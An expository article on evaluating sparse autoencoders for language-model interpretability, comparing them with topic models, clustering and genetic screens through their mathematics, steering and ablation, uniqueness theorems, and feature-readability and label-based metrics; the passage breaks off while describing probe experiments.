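# How evaluating sparse autoencoders differs from evaluating topic models, clustering and genetic screens

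## Sparse autoencoders, topic models, clustering and genetic screens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, from a few active entries in a large list. The list is the SAE's dictionary, and each entry is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or an error in computer code. Single neurons in the original network often don't correspond to any one such thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

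SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. The field has no agreed way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They had no gold-standard measure of quality, so they used the SAE's training loss as a proxy. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) explain that evaluation is difficult because there is no true set of features to compare against. People therefore borrow standards from older methods that also sort large amounts of data into candidates for further study, such as topic models, clustering and genetic screens, which look for the genes behind a trait. Whether a borrowed standard fits depends on what each method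 takes in, what it produces, and what one can do with the result.

### From an activation to a few features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a list of numbers called the activation. An SAE typically works on the activations of one layer. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released dictionaries for Qwen language models whose activations are 2,048 to 5,120 numbers long, and each dictionary has at least sixteen times as many entries as the activation has numbers. The extra entries reflect the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once.

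Call the activation x. The SAE's encoder turns it into a list of m feature activations:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its activation:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, c is a fixed offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions until x̂ is close to x over a very large number of activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues). The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², called the reconstruction loss, measures how close they are.

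That loss alone would not produce readable features. With more directions than the activation has numbers, an SAE could rebuild any activation by using a great many directions at once. Training therefore needs a sparsity rule, and both Anthropic papers use an L1 penalty, which charges for the total amount of feature activation:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. The formula assumes that each direction has length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions in proportion. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

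The top-k rule drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations for each token, setting the rest to zero. The Qwen Team uses a k of 50 or 100. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero when its activation is below that feature's learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

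In a toy example, an SAE receives an activation of two numbers, x = (2.2, 1.6), and has a dictionary of three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's three rows of weights are (1, −0.75), (−1, 1) and (0, 1.25), and all offsets are zero. Multiplying x by these rows gives 1.0, −0.6 and 2.0, and ReLU turns the −0.6 into zero. The decoder then computes 1.0 × (1, 0) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). The SAE has split the activation into one unit of feature 1 and two units of feature 3, with no error.

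But 2.2 units of feature 1 and 1.6 units of feature 2 would also rebuild x exactly. The L1 penalty is proportional to the total units, so it is lower for the split with feature 3 (3.0) than for this one (3.8). Under a top-k rule with k = 2, the two splits are equally good. The choice of sparsity rule therefore partly determines which features the autoencoder finds, and this activation alone can't show which split is correct.

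Real dictionaries are far larger. The three that Templeton and colleagues trained have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features are active on an average token. The reconstructions explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

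This procedure does not produce words. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, a number that the SAE computes, from a concept, a quality that a text has or lacks and that can be described in ordinary language. To call something "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is to propose that the feature matches the concept, which can be wrong even when the reconstruction is excellent.

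### Ablation and steering

Experimenters have unusual access to an artificial network. They can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. With an SAE, they can do the same to features.

Write the activation as x = x̂ + e, where e is the part that the SAE failed to rebuild. Now replace the activation of feature i with some chosen value v and leave e alone. The network's activation becomes

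x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

and the remaining layers run on x′ instead of x. Ablation means setting v to zero, or to a reference value such as the feature's average. With v at zero, the formula reduces to x′ = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αdᵢ, where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In the toy case, ablating feature 3 leaves (1.0, 0), and steering along it with α = 3 gives (4.0, 4.0).

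Passing x̂ to the later layers instead of x would change the output even if no feature had been touched. An experimenter who dropped e therefore could not tell the effect of changing a feature from the effect of a poor reconstruction. The appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a procedure that keeps e and clamps a feature, which means holding it at one value v for every token. By the formula above, this is steering with an α that varies from token to token. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation led Claude 3 Sonnet to describe itself as the bridge.

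The formulas also imply that ablating a feature to zero does nothing on an input where the feature is already inactive, whereas steering can have an effect on any input.

Wu and colleagues represent steering as a pair of outputs for the same prompt, the original and a counterfactual from the modified run. The experimenter can hold everything else fixed, including the random numbers that select each next token. Researchers in most sciences cannot do such an exact rerun, because only one of the two outcomes happens.

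### What the older tools take in and put out

A topic model takes a collection of documents, usually as word counts, and a number of topics to find. It outputs that many topics, each a list of probabilities over the vocabulary, and the proportions of the topics in each document. The best-known example, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as if it were generated by drawing a mixture of topics, then, for each word, drawing a topic from the mixture and a word from that topic. Fitting the model means finding topics and mixtures that would make the observed words probable. A person usually names a topic by reading its most probable words. Topic models are closely related to SAEs, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) derives the SAE's training objective from a model related to latent Dirichlet allocation.

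A clustering method groups items using some measure of how far apart they are. In k-means, a standard example, the user chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns k groups even if the data have no groups in them. Each item ends up in exactly one group, whereas a document can mix several topics and an activation can mix several features. Girrbach and Akata left BERTopic, a popular tool that clusters documents, out of their comparison of topic models because it assigns each document at most one topic.

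A genetic screen ranks genes by how much a trait changes in a population of cells or organisms when each gene stops working. In one common design, experimenters use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable one gene per cell in a culture of many millions of cells, so that each gene of interest is disabled in some of them. They expose the culture to a drug, let it grow, and sequence DNA from the surviving cells. If cells with a particular gene disabled have become much more common, losing that gene probably helps cells survive the drug. The top-ranked genes are called hits, and experimenters then test them individually.

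Genome-wide association studies also produce hits, but unlike genetic screens, they don't alter genes. Researchers read many people's DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions or more, and test at each position whether people who carry one variant differ in a trait from people who carry another. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a hit may merely be near the variant that affects the trait.

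The Qwen Team describes one way to find SAE features for steering, which is to compare each feature's average activation on texts that have some property with its average on texts that lack it. This works like an association study. Researchers can also ablate features one at a time and record how the output changes, as in a genetic screen.

### Three questions about the four tools

| Tool | Can one intervene on the thing found? | Can one rerun the process under study on the same case? | Does the thing found exist independently of the method? |
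|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, by ablation or steering while the network runs | Yes, exactly: same network, same input | Unsettled. The network exists, but no separate object fixes which directions are its features |
| Topic model | No. Editing a topic changes the fitted model and leaves the writing of the documents as it was | No. One can refit the model exactly, but the authors cannot write the corpus again | No physical object corresponds to a topic |
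| Clustering | Rarely. One can act on the members, but not on the grouping | Rarely. One can repeat the algorithm, but usually not whatever produced the items | The items do. The grouping may follow a real division, such as species, or none |
| Genetic screen | Yes. Disabling genes is the method | Approximately, on sister cells from the same line | Yes. A gene is a stretch of DNA that other methods can locate |

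None of these differences alone sets SAEs apart from all three older tools. Geneticists were disabling genes long before anyone ablated a feature. And if features lack a physical referent, so do topics and clusters. Bricken and colleagues decline to say whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They do take the appearance of similar features in two separately trained networks as a sign that features have some existence beyond one model. People could have much the same argument about topics, but they don't need to have it about genes, which are physical.

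The ability to rerun the process under study comes closest to separating SAEs from the other three methods. An SAE user can repeat the network's computation exactly. A topic model user who fixes the corpus and random seed gets identical topics every time, but this repeats the analysis, not the writing of the documents. Genetic screens come close to exact repetition because two cells of one line share nearly all their DNA, but they are still different cells. The SAE user's advantage comes from the network, though, and would exist without the SAE. Someone who clusters the output of a computer simulation can rerun the simulation just as exactly. Of the four methods, only SAEs allow screen-like interventions on exactly repeatable cases while producing findings that have no more outside confirmation than topics have.

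### Studying the network and studying the data

The favourable answers for SAEs in the table hold only when the goal is to understand the network itself. Peng and colleagues divide the uses of SAEs into understanding language models and understanding the world, and in the second use the network is only a tool for reading data.

Girrbach and Akata used one model to caption 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints and another to turn the captions into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text), then applied an SAE to the embeddings. Domestic scenes, one of the themes that varied most between periods, were especially common from 1780 to 1804 and declined afterwards. One could ablate a feature for kimono design and rerun the embedding model, but the results would be evidence only about that model, not about printmaking in Edo. For a question about the prints, the SAE therefore belongs in the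 same row of the table as the topic model.

Peng and colleagues describe a similar use on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selected features that predicted how many readers engaged, and described those features in words as hypotheses. They could then label the headlines for each concept directly, without the activations. An unreliable feature does limited damage here because the final check uses the headlines. Testing a claim that the network uses a feature, however, still requires the activations.

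The same dictionary can serve both purposes. When a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen Team found a strongly active Chinese-language feature. Suppressing it during generation made the Chinese text disappear, which is a finding about the network. The team also used its dictionaries to compare benchmarks, the sets of test questions developers use to score models. It listed which features each question activates and treated a benchmark as redundant if many of its questions activate the same ones. This conclusion is about the questions, although it depends on how one model represents them.

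An SAE is trained without information about what the network does with its activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that its features could in theory reflect structure in the training data alone, with no relevance to the network's function. In their data, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script feature is active. When they ablated the feature, the network became worse at predicting Arabic characters. That result depends on the network using the feature, whereas the 81% would be the same even if the rest of the network made no use of it.

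## What the mathematics of topic models and clustering says about sparse autoencoders

Girrbach and Akata give the best argument for judging SAEs by the standards of topic modelling. They derive the SAE's loss function from a topic model and conclude that features are "thematic components rather than steerable directions". The derivation gives good support for calling features thematic but very little for the claim about steering, because it doesn't cover the layers after the activation.

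### From a topic model to the SAE loss

Latent Dirichlet allocation generates the words of a document. Girrbach and Akata replace the words with vectors, so that their "continuous topic model" generates a document's embedding x. It has four steps:

1. Draw topic proportions θ₁, …, θₘ, which add up to one, from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over proportions).
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with average ρ. The contributions play the part of words.
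3. For each contribution, pick topic k with probability θₖ, draw a vector near that topic's direction dₖ, and multiply it by a random positive strength.
4. Add up the contributions, then add Gaussian noise with variance σ².

The strengths follow a gamma distribution with shape α₀, rate β and mean α₀/β. Three assumptions lead from this model to an SAE. A1 is that each document has very many tiny contributions, in the limit where ρ goes to infinity and α₀ to zero while their product approaches a fixed number κ. The total strength of topic k then follows a gamma distribution with shape κθₖ and rate β. A2 is that all contributions from topic k point exactly along dₖ. A3 is that, given the proportions θ, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

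Let s be the strength of all topics together, which follows a gamma distribution with shape κ and rate β. Each topic's share of s varies around θₖ, and it stays closer to θₖ the larger κ is. Girrbach and Akata therefore treat the shares as equal to θ, which gives x = s(θ₁d₁ + … + θₘdₘ) + noise. They then substitute a = sθ, so that aₖ = sθₖ for every topic:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + noise

This is the SAE's decoder without the fixed offset, and the aₖ are the feature activations. The toy activation from the previous section, with one unit of feature 1 and two units of feature 3, has s = 3 and proportions of 1/3, 0 and 2/3.

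Fitting the model to an embedding means finding the s and θ that are most probable given x. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of their posterior probability, which is, up to a constant,

‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) + βs + (1 − κ) log s + (1 − α₁) log θ₁ + … + (1 − αₘ) log θₘ

The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise, the two terms in s from its gamma distribution, and the rest from the Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are α₁, …, αₘ. Setting κ and every αₖ to one removes all the logarithms. Because the proportions add up to one, s is just the sum of the activations, which leaves

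‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) + β(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the L1 loss from the previous section, with λ = 2σ²β. For top-k SAEs, Girrbach and Akata drop A1 and fix the number of active topics in advance. They treat this as an approximation, since finding the exact solution would mean searching all possible sets of active topics.

This derivation has a weak step, because treating the shares as equal to θ requires a large κ, but removing the logarithm of s requires κ = 1. At κ = 1, the share of a topic with θₖ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so it is often far from θₖ. The same loss can also be derived more directly, without topics or documents. If each activation independently follows an exponential distribution with rate β, and the noise is Gaussian, then the most probable activations minimise exactly this loss. The SAE loss is therefore compatible with a topic model but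 doesn't imply one. The analogy still holds loosely, because both methods represent each item as a non-negative mixture of parts that all the items share.

### SAE topics compared with other topic models

Girrbach and Akata also tested SAEs as topic models. They used five text collections: news posts (18,846 documents), film reviews and restaurant reviews (50,000 each), Daily Mail articles (219,507) and tweets (1,183,728). They added three image collections, CIFAR100, Food101 and SUN397, with captions from a vision-language model. For each collection, they trained an SAE with 3,072 features and an L1 penalty.

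An SAE feature comes without a word list, so they fitted one for each feature by finding the word probabilities that best predict a document's words from its activations. They then used k-means to merge the features into 50 to 500 topics. A language model, Phi-4, judged the coherence of the topics in two ways. In the intruder test, it was given five of a topic's top 20 words and one word from another topic, and had to pick out the word that didn't belong. Random guessing would score about 17%. It also rated how well the top 20 words belong together, from 0 to 100. Diversity is the average distance between the word lists of different topics, so higher is better.

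| Data and number of topics | Measure | SAE topics | Best of eight baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 50 | Intruder test (%) | 54.3 | 44.6 |
| | Coherence rating | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| | Diversity | 3.67 | 3.87 |
| Text, 500 | Intruder test (%) | 40.5 | 31.8 |
| | Coherence rating | 71.2 | 59.6 |
| | Diversity | 3.57 | 3.70 |
| Images, 50 | Intruder test (%) | 42.6 | 42.3 |
| | Coherence rating | 85.1 | 80.4 |
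| | Diversity | 3.70 | 3.94 |
| Images, 500 | Intruder test (%) | 36.5 | 31.1 |
| | Coherence rating | 84.4 | 74.1 |
| | Diversity | 3.53 | 3.83 |

The SAE topics were the most coherent on average in every setting, and somewhat less diverse than those of the best baseline. Part of the SAE's lead in coherence comes from its consistency across datasets. CombinedTM, one of the stronger baselines, beat the SAE on the intruder test for news posts at 200 topics or more (48.1% against 39.3% at 300), but it scored no better than chance on tweets, and failures like this lower its average. Separately, Phi-4 rated whether topics that were active on a document were relevant to it. It rated 38.3% of the SAE topics as relevant, compared with 29.0% of those from the best baseline, so even the SAE often assigned topics that Phi-4 didn't find relevant.

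These are respectable results for a method not designed for topic modelling. But they apply to merged groups of features with fitted word lists, and a single feature could be much less coherent than the topic it is merged into.

### Whether a theme can steer

In a summary for general readers, Girrbach and Akata write that their result explains why SAEs sometimes disappoint as "control knobs" for AI behaviour. But their derivation describes only how embeddings arise. The effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to a changed activation, which the topic model doesn't include. Two networks could produce identical activations, and so have identical dictionaries, while their later layers respond differently to the same change.

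Girrbach and Akata ran no steering experiment. Their evidence that features steer poorly comes from other work, including *AxBench*, and doesn't depend on their derivation. A feature that represents a theme can still steer a model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is clearly thematic, and clamping it changed how the model described itself. The derivation supports a weaker claim, that if each embedding is a sum of several themes, there is no particular reason to expect one feature to control a whole behaviour.

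The topic model's assumptions may also fit token activations less well than document embeddings. Girrbach and Akata model one embedding per document or image, whereas much interpretability work uses the activation at each token. A document contains many words, so its embedding could plausibly combine many small contributions from topics. The activation at a single token also represents grammar and possible next words, which aren't themes of the text. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, but the topic model treats every embedding as a separate draw. Independence between topics (A3) is doubtful even for documents, since a feature for jazz will rarely be active without one for music. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that A3 limits their derivation to SAEs with independent features.

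### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A method can find coherent themes without there being one correct set of themes to find. For clustering, the best-known result on this question is negative. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered rules that take the distances between pairs of items and return a grouping. He asked for three properties:

- Scale invariance: measuring the distances in feet instead of metres leaves the groups unchanged.
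- Richness: for every possible grouping of the items, some set of distances leads the rule to return it.
- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Kleinberg proved that no rule has all three. The blog post *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* gives an example of a sensible rule that fails. The rule joins two items if their distance is at most some fraction of the largest distance in the data. If the fraction is one half and three items are all 1 apart, the cut-off is 0.5, so each item forms its own group. Suppose two of the items then move to 2 apart while the other distances stay at 1. Consistency requires the same three groups, because only items in different groups have moved apart. But the cut-off has risen to 1, so the rule now joins all three items into one group.

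A rule can have two of the properties but not all three. Fixing the number of groups, as in k-means, rules out richness. Consistency may also not be desirable. If the items in one group draw together around two separate points, it seems reasonable to split the group into two.

If an SAE had to reconstruct each activation with exactly one feature at strength one, its best feature directions would be the centres that k-means tries to find. Kleinberg's theorem doesn't extend to SAEs in general, because an SAE takes vectors instead of distances and its features can overlap, but similar trade-offs do apply to SAEs. The L1 loss, for example, is not scale invariant. Doubling every activation x multiplies the squared error by four but the penalty by only two, which has the same effect as halving λ. The top-k rule avoids this problem but requires choosing the number of active features in advance.

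### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The theory of sparse dictionaries also has a positive result. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that a true dictionary of m directions exists and that every data point is an exact sum of at most k of them. Under two further conditions, they prove that the data determine the dictionary, except for the order and scale of its directions. Nobody could recover the order, or the scale, because rescaling a direction can be offset by rescaling its activations.

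The spark condition is that two different lists of activations, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same data point. The toy dictionary of three directions in two dimensions fails this condition at k = 2, which is why one data point could be split in two equally sparse ways. The condition requires any 2k of the directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

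The data must also cover the possible combinations of directions. In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random data points for each set of k directions are enough. If an algorithm then reconstructs all the data exactly, using m directions in total and at most k for each data point, it must have found the true dictionary.

That is far more data than anyone could collect. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 10¹⁶¹ different sets of 50 features, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. But the theorem shows only that this much data is sufficient, and Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments that succeeded with less.

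*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes several of these requirements. It allows noise and proves that the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise, provided the noise is small enough. The data need to include only m well-chosen sets of directions, although the number of points for each set is still enormous. The learned dictionary can also be larger than the true one, but the guarantee then covers only some of the true directions. In a construction where each direction belongs to 50 of the sets, the guarantee no longer holds once the learned dictionary is about 2% too large.

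### Atomic features

SAE researchers train dictionaries of very different sizes and don't know the true size, if there is one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) study this problem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model represents every possible input as a sum of at most K out of M "atomic" directions, with non-negative activations. They also assume a stronger form of the spark condition, which keeps the sums for different sparse lists of activations well apart.

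The paper proves that if the inputs are varied enough, no dictionary can describe all of them exactly with fewer than K active features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active features on some inputs. In the paper's example, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day coins one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need that word plus another for "no pavement", which is no shorter than having separate words for tree and pavement. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more features at a time.

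Real SAEs are probably too small to represent every atom, and they never reconstruct their inputs perfectly. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. If a dictionary of size m uses the right sparsity and comes close enough to the lowest possible loss, it contains close matches for the most common atoms. An atom is common enough if it is active more often than some constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common. This guarantee can be weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of m, although the SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

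The recovery principle assumes that any atom can be active without any other. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for hierarchies, in which a child feature such as jazz is active only when its parent, music, is active. This version guarantees that an SAE recovers when each feature is active, but not its direction. Take a parent with direction d₁ and a child with direction d₂. For any positive number t,

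a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ = (a₁ + ta₂)d₁ + a₂(d₂ − td₁)

Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs, but steering along d₂ differs from steering along d₂ − td₁. Two dictionaries could therefore have each feature active on exactly the same examples and still give different results when used for steering.

The theory predicts that common features will persist as SAEs grow. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings that a Gemini model from Google and a model called Nemotron produced from 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match in every larger SAE. Two directions matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which means they were at most 46 degrees apart. Random directions would rarely match, because in thousands of dimensions they are nearly always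 close to 90 degrees apart.

SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15%. This difference makes it less likely that the SAEs matched only because the collections were similar.

The theory also predicts that a broad feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return as the dictionary grows further. A Gemini feature for the prefix "a" did this. But the pattern went away when the team let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, so an overly strict sparsity limit may have caused it.

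The results fit the theory better than they fit the view that larger SAEs simply replace broad features with narrow ones, but they don't establish that atoms exist. Different SAEs might learn similar directions because of common patterns in text, even if the model had no fixed set of atoms. Retraining an SAE from a new random seed also changes many of its features.

### Which conditions hold in language models

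No one has shown that a language model meets all the conditions of any of these uniqueness theorems.

| Condition | What researchers know |
|---|---|
| Activations are sums of a few fixed directions | Unproven. SAE reconstructions leave part of the variance unexplained |
| Different sparse lists give different activations | Plausible. Almost all dictionaries meet the spark condition if activations have at least 2k numbers, but no one knows an efficient way to check a given dictionary |
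| Features occur in enough different combinations | Doubtful, because some features seem to depend on others |
| The SAE has the right size and sparsity | Unknown, because no one knows the true values |
| Training comes close to the best dictionary | Unproven. Hillar and Sommer note that convergence is hard to prove for such algorithms |

The condition on combinations is probably the furthest from being true. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur without the others. Yet in their largest Gemini SAE they found 114,762 pairs of features that look like parent and child, including jazz and John Coltrane. If the Coltrane feature is never active without the jazz feature, the theorem doesn't apply. Taken literally, the condition also requires infinitely many inputs for each set of two or more atoms, which is impossible for a model with a limited vocabulary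 and input length, but this idealisation is harmless. The dependence between features is a more serious problem, and the version of the theorem for hierarchies covers only families of one parent and two children.

The evidence for the atomic theory, like the evidence for SAE topic models, comes from embeddings of whole texts. Peng and colleagues say a natural next step is to test the theory on activations inside language models.

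## Judging features by readability and by known labels

No one can yet prove that a language model's dictionary is the right one, so researchers mostly judge dictionaries by looking at their features. Like topic modellers, SAE researchers check whether people can make sense of a feature, and like many people who evaluate clusterings, they compare features with existing labels. Both checks need only observational evidence, gathered by running the network on ordinary inputs without changing anything inside it.

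### Intruder words and coherence scores

One way to compare topic models is by held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to documents outside its training data. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) compared this measure with human judgement, using the intruder test that Girrbach and Akata later gave to a language model. In this test, people try to pick out the one word in a list that doesn't belong to the topic. This intruder is improbable in the topic but probable in another, so people can't find it just by looking for a rare word. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of painting, paintings, painter, literary, poems and casualties. If most people choose "casualties", the topic is coherent.

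Chang and colleagues found that topic models with better held-out likelihood could have less meaningful topics. An SAE's training loss also measures fit, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee more readable features.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and topic modellers largely replaced them with an automatic score, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It measures how often two words occur close together in a reference collection of texts:

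NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / (−log P(a, b))

Here P(a) is the share of short passages that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. The score is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and one if neither occurs without the other. If each word appears in 1% of passages and they appear together in 0.1%, the score is log 10 / log 1000, or one third. A topic scores well if pairs of its top words score well.

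NPMI agreed reasonably well with human judgements of older topic models. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers on newer, neural topic models. All forty claimed better coherence, but the team found no systematic human evaluation in them. They then compared an older model, latent Dirichlet allocation, with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, using at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic. A neural model called D-VAE scored clearly best on NPMI. People did better on the intruder test with D-VAE's topics but rated the older model's topics higher. When the team compared random sets of topics, 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI were absent from the human scores.

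One reason is that NPMI gives higher scores to specialist vocabulary. Crowdworkers said they knew the words only 70% of the time for D-VAE, compared with over 90% for the other two models. The intruder test can also undervalue a topic. One topic from the *Times* included bedroom, bath, taxes, market and broker, all words from the newspaper's property listings. Only 23% of people found the intruder, although someone studying the newspaper might find the topic useful.

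### Automated descriptions of features

A dictionary can have millions of features, so language models do most of the reading. The basic method, as Peng and colleagues explain in *Position*, is to show a language model some texts on which a feature is strongly active and others on which it is not, and ask what the active texts have in common. The answer is the feature's automated description. Researchers then score the description on new examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses three kinds of score:

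- Simulation: a language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature is on each text, from 0 to 10.
- Detection: the language model decides which texts activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the language model sees texts with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the description.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a fuzzing example for a feature described as words for the tight end position in American football. The marked words fit that description in one text ("tight end") but not in another, about coaches ("about" and "men"). Fuzzing can therefore expose a description that matches the right texts but the wrong words.

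These scores depend on which examples are used. The description "sport" would do well at detection for the tight end feature if all the inactive texts were about cooking, but badly if they were about tennis. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in scores, so comparing dictionaries is of little use unless both were scored with the same pipeline.

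The intruder test doesn't need a description of the feature. A judge sees several texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), human and language-model scores correlated at 0.84. The human scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. In Hoyle and colleagues' study, the correlation between NPMI and human intruder scores was never above 0.43. The comparison is rough because the material was different, but language models seem to be better substitutes for human readers than NPMI was. Features were also easier to read at their highest activations, so a description based only on the strongest examples can make a feature look cleaner than it is.

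Some feature descriptions are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that picked out Italian items almost perfectly but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", was not active on the French phrase for living room, an error that a scoring set of English texts would not reveal.

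### What readers need from a topic and from a feature

A historian might use a topic model to find newspaper articles about strikes. The topic is useful if its top words make sense and the articles are about strikes, whether or not the journalists had anything like this topic in mind. Hoyle and colleagues therefore want evaluation to start from the needs of the people who study a particular collection of texts.

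People who study a network usually also want to know whether it uses a feature to produce its output, and they can't tell this from how readable the feature is. A description covers only the inputs that activate a feature, so it would be just as accurate if the later layers ignored the feature. Researchers have even found readable features in networks with random weights.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes what activates a feature from how the feature affects the model's output. It first finds the tokens that the feature's direction would promote if it acted directly on the output. A feature has a high input score if it is active on those tokens, and a high output score if amplifying it makes the model produce them. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant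 to the concept. An automated description based on activating texts is closer to an input score, so it could easily lead someone to choose a feature that steers badly.

### Cluster labels

People often evaluate a clustering by comparing it with labels that the algorithm did not use. The simplest measure is purity, the share of items whose label is the most common one in their cluster. Suppose three articles are about sport and three about politics, and a method puts two sport articles and one politics article in one cluster and the rest in another. Four of the six articles have their cluster's most common label, so purity is 67%. But purity would be 100% if every article had its own cluster, which would be useless.

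The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by counting pairs of items:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label, and E is the number expected by chance given the group sizes. M is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a label. In the example, S is 2, E is 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4 and M is 6, so the index is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. If every article is in its own cluster, the index is 0.

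Both measures treat the labels as correct. In *Clustering: Science or Art?*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argue that no one can evaluate a clustering without knowing what its user wants to do with it. Hennig argues in *What Are the True Clusters?* that what counts as a true cluster also depends on the aim. Someone could reasonably sort the six articles by tone instead of subject, and the result might be what they needed even if it agreed poorly with the subject labels.

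SAE features overlap, so neither measure applies to them directly. Researchers instead take one label at a time and test whether one or a few features predict it. The usual metric is AUC, the probability that a random example with the label gets a higher score than a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. A text can activate features for both subject and tone, so one dictionary can represent both, whereas a clustering has to group texts by one or the other. But a dictionary can still do badly on a label if it has no feature for that concept, however good its other features are.

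### The 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether a tweet is happy. For each task they trained probes, which are classifiers that use a model's activations as input. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google with publicly available SAEs.

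The ordinary probes used the model's activation at the last token of each text. The five types were logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes used feature activations at the same token. For each task, the team selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

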